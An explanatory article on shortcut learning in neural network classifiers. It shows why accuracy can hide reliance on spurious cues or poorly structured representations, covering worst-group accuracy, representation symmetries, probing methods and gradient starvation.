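# Shortcut learning behind high accuracy: why classifiers can score well on poorly structured representations

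## What shortcut learning is and what accuracy measures

In machine learning, shortcut learning occurs when a model reaches correct answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right label in its data. For example, a model that sorts photographs of animals may rely on the landscape behind them. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of test items that the model labels correctly. It stays high as long as new photographs resemble the old ones, because the cue still predicts the label. The model can fail when the usual cue is missing, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

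*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, found research on shortcut learning scattered under the names "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour". The last term comes from a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the faces of the people questioning him. The vocabulary has not settled since, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses three of the names in its title.

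### Encoder, head and test set

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. We can divide a neural network classifier into two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns the input x into a vector of numbers, Φ(x), called the input's representation or embedding. The head, usually a single linear layer w, turns the representation into one score per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the whole classifier as the composition w ∘ Φ.

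ResNet-50, an image network used in several of the experiments below, represents each photograph as 2,048 numbers, which define a point in a space with 2,048 axes. A linear head divides that space with flat boundaries. To be classified correctly, the points of each class only need to fall on the right side of the boundaries, so many different arrangements of the points give correct answers.

Accuracy is the fraction of test items that a classifier labels correctly. The calculation uses only the predicted and true labels, so accuracy does not measure how the classifier represents the items or what its labels are based on.

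What accuracy measures therefore depends on where the test items come from. Researchers commonly collect one pool of data, shuffle it, and set part of it aside for testing. This produces an in-distribution test set, which follows the same statistical pattern as the training set. Memorised answers don't help with new photographs, so the test exposes a model that has only memorised its training photographs. But if a model depends on an accidental pattern found throughout the pool, the test cannot reveal this, because shuffling puts the pattern in both sets. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular benchmark of handwritten digits derived from the NIST collection. The NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but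 destroyed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

The alternative is a shifted test set, in which the link between the accidental cue and the label is absent or reversed. Wildlife pictures from new locations approximate such a test set. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten locations in the American Southwest. The network mislabelled 19.06% of pictures that the same cameras took on other days and 41.04% of pictures from nine new locations in the same region, with much the same mix of animals. Cropping every picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first, so the background was probably not the only thing that had changed.

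### The definition of a shortcut

Most later work uses the framework from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding test conditions. In this framework, only some of all possible decision rules fit the training data. Fewer also succeed on an in-distribution test, and fewer still keep working when the test data differ systematically from the training data. This last group includes the intended solution, while shortcuts pass the in-distribution test but fail on the shifted data.

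Their toy case is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move elsewhere, because it has learned to use location. It could also have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, three of the same researchers point out that location and shape are equally valid solutions under this training set-up. People prefer shape, but nothing in the data indicates that preference.

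Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the intended task. The Darmstadt survey accordingly defines relevant features relative to a task. If the task is about animals, the animal is the core feature and the background is a confounder, which here means an irrelevant property that correlates with the label in the data. (Causal statistics uses "confounder" more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables.) If the task is about habitats, the roles swap. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being near water, from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature appearing on the pictures of only one class. A more representative sample would remove the correlation between signature and class, but not the one between waterbirds and water.

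### Cows, camels and 95%

Arjovsky and colleagues popularised a thought experiment about cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Beery and colleagues had earlier run real photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

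Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and 95% of them show the animal on its usual ground. One classifier uses only the background, predicting "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Another uses only the animal and makes occasional mistakes on any background.

| Photographs | Number | Background rule correct | Animal rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 451 |
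| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 | 451 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| **Accuracy on all 1,000** | | **95%** | **95%** |
| Accuracy with balanced backgrounds | | 50% | 95.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 94.9% |

Both classifiers score 95%. The background rule gets all 50 exceptions wrong, and it does no better than chance when cows and camels appear equally often on grass and sand.

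Rare exceptions have little effect on overall accuracy. If q is the share of test photographs with the usual background, a is the accuracy on those, and b is the accuracy on the exceptions, then overall accuracy is q·a + (1 − q)·b. When q is 0.95, getting every exception wrong instead of right lowers accuracy by only five percentage points. For the background rule, a is 1 and b is 0, so its accuracy equals q, which is a property of the photograph collection. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a formal test problem with three training environments, in which animal and background agree 95%, 97% and 99% of the time. A pure background rule would have those same accuracies, even though the rule is identical in all three environments.

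The standard remedy is worst-group accuracy, shown in the last row of the table. It is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by splitting the test set by every combination of class and confounder. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto land or water scenes. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed waterbirds on land. In the test set, they divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. To calculate the ordinary average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

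A ResNet-50 trained until it fitted the training images perfectly had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and scored 60.0% on its worst group. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Average accuracy differed by 3.5 percentage points between the two runs, while worst-group accuracy differed by more than 53.

Worst-group accuracy also has limits. Measuring it requires someone to already suspect the confounder and to have labelled the test items for it. It is noisy when groups are small, so with only 25 cows on sand, one photograph changes the accuracy by four percentage points. A good score also may not hold if the make-up of the rare group changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a training method called PDE slightly outscored its rivals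 in the worst group of the original data, but its score fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

### Three questions behind one figure

Accuracy measures how often a classifier's answers are right on a particular test set. It does not directly show which features of the input produced those answers or how the representation is organised, though a high score can tempt readers to draw conclusions about both.

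Experts sometimes infer how a model works from its correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption", the belief that a machine that performs like a human must work like one. A recent dispute over image collections is an example. Liu and He trained a network to tell which of three large web collections a photograph came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and researchers took such results as evidence that the collections differ in content. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that twenty people in the same study had scored only 45.4%, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. The collections differ in their original image resolution, and resizing the pictures to a common size leaves traces of it. Networks did well at the task even on computer-generated patterns with no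 recognisable content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs by the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder that is less sensitive to such traces, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. DINOv2 may miss some real differences in content, but the 84.7% accuracy was poor evidence that such differences exist.

The same doubt applies to large models with broad training. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. OpenAI's o3 got 85.48% of ordinary questions right, but on 124 questions whose images contained a misleading cue it got 29.03%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The researchers had picked those 124 questions from the errors of another model, GPT-4o, so the gap shows that such failures exist but is little evidence of how common they are. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for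 Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B on images that kept an object's usual context but not the object, and the model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of them. All the models in both studies are now several generations old.

Reliance on the wrong feature does not prove that the representation is bad. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. They then showed the same network the same kinds of birds on plain grey, and the figure rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network that had only ever seen birds on grey. The encoder had kept the information about the bird, and the background was swaying the decision. (It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a standard collection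 of labelled photographs, which may have supplied some of that information.)

A classifier can also avoid shortcuts and still have a poorly structured representation. An encoder could find the animal in every photograph, ignore the ground, and map all cows to one point and all camels to another. Its answers would be right, and for the right reason, on any mix of backgrounds. But a calf and a bull would have the same representation, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart in any later task.

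That imaginary encoder has a collapsed representation, where variation has shrunk to a few directions or to a single point per class. A representation can also be fractured, with one regularity encoded several times in disconnected pieces. If it is entangled, properties that vary independently in the world cannot be read or changed separately. A confounder can also organise a representation, so that inputs lie close together because they share something irrelevant, such as the hospital where the X-rays were taken.

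Confounders of this last kind need not be visible. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, showed that camera model and JPEG compression, as well as content, influence which images an encoder places close together. To find out why, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, recompressed the photographs, and varied how many received their class's setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured accuracy by labelling every test photograph according to its nearest neighbours in the representation. As more training photographs received their class's setting, accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same scheme and fell on the original ones. When all of them did, a plot of two classes showed the points separated by compression setting, with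 the classes almost completely mixed.

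## Why the same accuracy allows very different representations

A linear head can compensate for changes in the representation beneath it, so two classifiers can give identical answers while arranging their inputs quite differently. The classifier's scores are wΦ(x), the head w applied to the representation Φ(x). Now take any invertible matrix Q, meaning a linear transformation that another matrix, Q⁻¹, exactly reverses. Multiply the representation by Q and the head by Q⁻¹:

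(wQ⁻¹)(QΦ(x)) = wΦ(x)

The two matrices cancel, so the scores stay the same for every input. Some choices of Q rotate the representation, which preserves all distances between items. Others stretch or slant it, and this can change which items lie close together.

### Four items, three representations

Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each item, and each is either 1 or −1. The class is the sign of x₁, the core feature, while x₂ is irrelevant. The simplest representation copies both numbers, and the head with weights (1, 0) outputs x₁.

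Suppose Q adds five times x₂ to the first coordinate, so the representation becomes (x₁ + 5x₂, x₂). The matching head is (1, −5), because (x₁ + 5x₂) − 5x₂ = x₁.

| Item (x₁, x₂) | Class | New representation | Score | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | (6, 1) | 6 − 5 = 1 | (4, 1), class − |
| (1, −1) | + | (−4, −1) | −4 + 5 = 1 | (−6, −1), class − |
| (−1, 1) | − | (4, 1) | 4 − 5 = −1 | (6, 1), class + |
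| (−1, −1) | − | (−6, −1) | −6 + 5 = −1 | (−4, −1), class + |

All four scores have the right sign, so the linear head still has 100% accuracy. But each item's nearest neighbour is two units away and belongs to the other class, while the other member of its own class is about 10.2 units away. A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) test, which labels each item by the k other items closest to it, therefore gets all four wrong with k = 1. The irrelevant x₂ now determines which items are close together, much as the JPEG settings did in the ImageNet experiment of Stojnić and colleagues.

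A different Q has the opposite effect. Multiplying x₁ by five, and dividing the head's weight by five, moves the classes apart, and the 1-NN test gets every item right. (In the original representation, each item has one neighbour of each class at two units, so the test is a tie.)

The three networks compute the same function, so they score the same on every test set, including those with distribution shift. The arrangement matters when someone uses the representation for another purpose, such as finding similar items or training a new head on a few examples. Researchers disagree about how much it matters for the network's own behaviour.

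### Which solutions fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network. A matrix W₁ turns the input into a hidden representation and a matrix W₂ turns that into the output, with nothing nonlinear in between. They described each representation by its similarity matrix, which lists the dot product for every pair of items and does not change when the representation rotates. They derived exact formulas for all the weights that minimize training error and divided these solutions into four families. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squared entries.

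| Family | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

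Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on the particular weights. In one demonstration, a network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers could choose a general solution whose hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items were more similar the closer they stood in the hierarchy.

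The four items show the effect of the minimum-norm conditions. The squared weights of the two layers add up to 3 for the representation that copies both numbers and 53 for the slanted one. The smallest possible total is 2, and a network reaches it only by dropping x₂, which puts (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the same point. A task-specific representation therefore reflects the training task, but it may have lost information that another task would need.

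Braun and colleagues examined three possible advantages that could explain why a network ends up with a task-specific representation. Two of them, lower error on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs, depend only on the product W₂W₁. Q cancels from this product, so neither advantage gives a reason to prefer one representation over another.

Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. Large hidden activations magnify errors in W₂, and large readout weights magnify errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights. For the four items, this sum is 134 in the slanted network and 9 in the one that copies both numbers. The lowest possible value is 4, which only minimum representation-norm solutions reach, so robustness to weight noise does select task-specific representations.

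These results complicate a common way of comparing networks, in which researchers use linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. Braun and colleagues tried this on pairs of networks that computed the same function and on pairs that computed different ones. How well the prediction worked depended mainly on which families the two solutions came from, and much less on whether the functions matched.

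The full theory covers only two-layer linear networks. It describes which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. However, gradient descent, the usual training method, may well tend to find solutions with small weights.

### Nonlinear networks

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An arbitrary Q does not pass through such a function unchanged, which might leave less freedom to alter the representation. Braun and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons and recorded the activations for 1,024 training images in a square grid. They then adjusted the weights until the grid, viewed as a picture, showed two elephants, while requiring every training image to keep its predicted label.

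That constraint applied only to predicted labels on the training set, so the network's scores and its answers on new images could still change. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered networks in ways that kept the output exactly the same, for example by adding neurons with no outgoing connections. When they added noise to the weights, the test error of the altered networks rose faster than that of the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

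Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, developed the theory for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function exactly as it was. They proved that a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden representation through only three operations:

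- **Scaling.** In a ReLU network, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights. Its activations double, and its contribution to the similarity matrix quadruples.
- **Duplication.** One can copy a neuron and split its outgoing weights between the copies.
- **Addition.** One can add neurons whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out, but whose activations still count towards the similarity matrix.

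Wider networks can change their representations more without changing their function. Theiss and colleagues measured how much the correlation between a network's similarity matrix and a fixed reference, such as one computed from brain recordings, could vary while the network's function stayed the same. For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, the correlation can typically come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 test images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to allow this range.

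As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can make the similarity matrix unique again, but only if the features meet certain conditions. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. The theory does not cover deeper networks, and even with one hidden layer, it may not cover every change that preserves the function.

These constructions show that such differences are possible, but training might never produce them. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether it does by training 20 pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same order.

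Average accuracy was 98.6% for one training order and 98.5% for the other. Mutlu compared the representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two similarity matrices match up to scale and 0 when they are unrelated. Average CKA over two layers was 0.847. In five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, it was 0.810 at the end. CKA was also about the same when both networks had seen all ten digits from the start and only the order of upright and rotated images differed.

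The networks in a pair disagreed on 2.74% of test predictions, so they had similar accuracy but not identical functions. The size of 0.153 is also hard to judge without a comparison pair that differs only in something trivial, such as how the images were shuffled. The networks had not lost information about the digits. Mutlu froze each one and trained a new linear head on it, and accuracy differed between the two training orders by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled images per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. MNIST is an easy task, and larger networks might behave differently.

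Conclusions about whether two representations differ also depend on the similarity measure. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, trained networks on the same task from small or large initial weights. Small weights lead a network to learn features of the task, while large weights keep it close to its random starting point. The two kinds of network looked almost identical under the Procrustes measure, which rotates one network's set of representation points onto the other's and measures the remaining difference. They differed clearly under the researchers' own measure, which compares distances along the curved surface that the points form.

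### How much a linear head can do alone

A linear head can also succeed when the representation has no structure related to the labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, which means that in d dimensions every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. The number of separable labellings is then

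C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose k" for k = 0 to d − 1]

The underlying geometry is much older: Cover and Efron credit Steiner with a proof for two and three dimensions in 1826.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces Cover's argument, which adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first N points extends in two ways if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and applying the rule repeatedly produces the formula.

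The base version of BERT, a widely studied language model, represents each word as 768 numbers. For 768 points in 768 dimensions, the formula adds up all the binomial coefficients and gives 2⁷⁶⁸, the number of possible labellings, so every labelling is separable. For 1,536 points, it adds up exactly half of the coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. With more points, the share falls quickly. An approximation in the teaching notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives about 5% for 1,600 points and about 1 in 29,000 for 1,700.

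Perfect separation of 700 training items by a linear head in 768 dimensions is weak evidence of a good representation. If the items are in general position, a linear head could separate them perfectly even with labels assigned at random.

Real data often have more structure than the theorem assumes. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position, and that counting them exactly becomes harder. For example, two of the four items, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), lie on one line through the origin, so any boundary through the origin that misses them puts them on opposite sides. The same is true of the other two items, so only 4 of the 16 labellings are separable, whereas the formula would give 8. When all the points lie in a smaller subspace, the dimension of that subspace replaces d. If a 768-dimensional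 representation used only 50 directions, the halfway mark would fall from 1,536 points to 100.

Cover's theorem is about fitting given points. A head that has fitted coin-flip labels does no better than chance on new items whose labels are also coin flips, so accuracy on a separate test set is stronger evidence than training accuracy. But test accuracy can also mislead when the same items, or near copies of them, appear in both the training and test sets.

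### Checking what a probe has learned

Researchers often investigate a representation by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property from the frozen representation. Others use small neural networks as probes. High accuracy may mean that the representation encodes the property in a usable form, but it may also mean that the probe itself learned the task from other information in the representation.

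Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to separate these explanations in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context, and trained probes to predict parts of speech such as noun or verb. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" received the tag for adverbs, every occurrence of "dog" had that tag. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

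| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, because words recur and a probe that recognises common words gets most of the random tags right. With about 950,000 training words in some 1,000 dimensions, it could not have fitted a separate arbitrary label for each occurrence.

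Two representations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer partly because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

That explanation reveals a weakness in the method, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Random tags are easy to predict wherever word identity is easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags. Selectivity would have ranked it worst of the methods compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that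 the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation.

Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes. Control tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut the probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, predict whether copying a hidden state from one run of a language model into another will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than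 this control, so position alone did not explain their performance.

### Measuring the effort behind an accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better the representations predict the labels, the shorter her message can be.

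In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob cannot predict anything at first, so each of the first t₁ labels costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, and a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain on the larger set and continue. The total is

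L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum runs over all the later labels, each predicted by a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. In the second version, variational coding, Alice also sends the probe's weights, so a complicated probe adds to the cost directly.

The clearest case is ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Probes scored 96.3% on random tags and only 93.7% on real parts of speech, so selectivity was negative. A word's random tag depends only on the word, but its part of speech can also depend on context, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. The online code was still much shorter for parts of speech, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for random tags, because the probe needed much more data to learn the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy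 was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for parts of speech in all ten.

Their results for the upper layers disagree with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores. The first layer had the shorter code for parts of speech, 96 kilobits against 115 for the second, but the second had the higher selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the property, whereas selectivity subtracts how easily it can memorise words. Which layer represents parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure used.

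Code length also shows more clearly than accuracy what training adds. In another set of experiments, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The effect was similar but smaller with Mutlu's new heads, where the difference between the two training orders was visible with 50 labelled images per digit and almost gone with 500.

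### Examining the geometry directly

All these methods depend on training a probe, and different probes can give different answers. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tried to avoid choosing a probe by examining how the labelled points are arranged in the representation. Their algorithm starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. A cluster's convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all its points.

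If the algorithm ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. On a part-of-speech task with 17 tags, it found 17 clusters in the base version of BERT and 1,487 in the large version of RoBERTa, a related model. A linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of the RoBERTa training points, so the cluster count is very sensitive to small failures of separation. The algorithm is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest possible number of clusters, so a count of 1,487 suggests that perfect separation failed but is a poor measure of how badly. A count of 17 is not strong evidence of good structure, because separation is easy in a space with many dimensions.

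The distances between clusters are more informative. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on the part-of-speech task, the smallest gap between two clusters grew from 0.30 to 0.77, while the best classifier's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 95.9%. Before fine-tuning, 99% of the best classifier's confusions were between pairs of tags in the closest of three distance bands. But that band contained 102 of the 136 possible pairs, so a large share of the errors would have fallen there even if distance had no effect.

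The four items show the difference between counting clusters and measuring gaps. Like the original, the slanted representation has two clusters, one per class, but the gap between them is 0.39 units instead of 2.

### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

Selectivity does not reveal whether a representation is stretched or slanted, because a linear probe with no penalty on large weights can adjust them to compensate for any Q on both the real task and the control task. A k-NN test has no weights to adjust, so it uses the distances as they are. Every direction of variation contributes to those distances, even if it is unrelated to the label.

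Reporting linear-probe and k-NN accuracy side by side is therefore useful. If the probe does well and k-NN does badly, the representation contains the class information, but other sources of variation dominate the distances. In the slanted version of the four items, for example, the probe scores 100% and k-NN scores 0%. Such a representation may work well with a new linear head but poorly for finding similar items.

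k-NN can also score higher than a linear classifier. Suppose each class is split into two tight clumps at diagonally opposite corners of a square. k-NN classifies every point correctly because each point's nearest neighbours share its class, but no straight line gets more than three of the four clumps right. With more dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate the classes, so the gap can disappear even though each class is still split.

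The size of the gap depends on technical choices such as k, the distance measure and the scaling of each coordinate. Whitening is a useful check because it makes the representation vary equally in all directions, which removes every effect of Q except a rotation. If k-NN accuracy then rises to the level of the linear probe, stretching probably explains the gap. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise, so the result is harder to interpret if accuracy doesn't rise.

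A small gap does not guarantee reliable neighbourhoods. *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues, 2026) uses sonar images of a Norwegian coral reef in which many patches of seabed appear two or more times, seen from different positions. A linear probe on the general-purpose encoder DINOv3 detected coral well, with an AUC of 0.93 (the chance that a random patch with coral scores higher than one without). But when the researchers compared the ten nearest neighbours of a patch in one image with those of the same patch in another image, only 1.3% matched on average.

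A linear probe can succeed by using one good direction, so Horsley and colleagues also ran a k-NN classifier, which did not change their results. The same patch had almost entirely different neighbours from one image to the next, but those neighbours still tended to have the right label. The representation could therefore be used to tell coral from bare seabed even though it could not be used to recognise the same patch in different images.

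## Why training favours shortcuts, and whether they sit in the encoder or the classifier

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest at that moment. A network can therefore come to rely mostly on a cue that is easy to extract before a harder, more reliable feature has had much effect.

### How an easy cue uses up the gradient

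Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If z_k is the score for class k and p_k is the probability it produces, the gradient is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every other class.

With two classes, a single score f is enough. The label y is 1 or −1, and the margin m = yf is positive when the answer is right. The gradient with respect to f then has size

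1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

This number multiplies an example's entire contribution to a weight update. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so an example that the network already classifies confidently has little further influence on any weight, whichever feature produced the confidence.

Suppose 95% of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the classifier is linear, with one weight for the background and one for the animal. The background feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal feature always has the correct sign but is small, at 0.1 for cows and −0.1 for camels. Both weights start at zero. The table shows the average push from gradient descent on each weight as the background weight grows, ignoring the animal feature's small contribution to the score.

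| Background weight | Influence of a usual photograph | Influence of an exception | Push on background weight | Push on animal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.219 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.069 | 0.016 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

At first, the push on the background weight is nine times the push on the animal weight. The background weight levels off near 2.94, the natural logarithm of 95/5, where the pushes on it from the usual photographs and from the 5% that are exceptions cancel out. By then, the push on the animal weight has fallen to about a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the exceptions. If 99% of the photographs had the usual background, the push on the animal weight would fall to about 4%.

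With steps of size 1, the background weight passes 2 after 11 steps, but the animal feature takes about 2,400 steps to outweigh the background on the exceptions. If training stops before then, the classifier uses the background rule. This may help explain why the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues did much worse on its worst group after one pass through the data than after it had fitted the training set.

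Researchers call this effect gradient starvation (Pezeshki et al., 2021). It is one possible cause of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a further problem with large networks. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the network can fit the remaining exceptions by memorising them one at a time. The exceptions then have less influence on training too, although they were the examples for which the core feature was most needed.

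### Predictivity and availability

The animal feature in this example was faint by design. To find out which features are easy for real networks, Hermann and Lampinen studied untrained networks in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained linear probes on the upper layers of two image networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

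They then trained networks on images in which two of the properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less strongly represented property was sometimes harder to read than before training. In other experiments, an easy feature could suppress a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

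*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two.

The researchers generated datasets from two hidden numbers per item, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number came from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the class. It was 0.9 for the core feature and at most 0.9 for the shortcut. The researchers then placed each number along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. They could make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger constant, or less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

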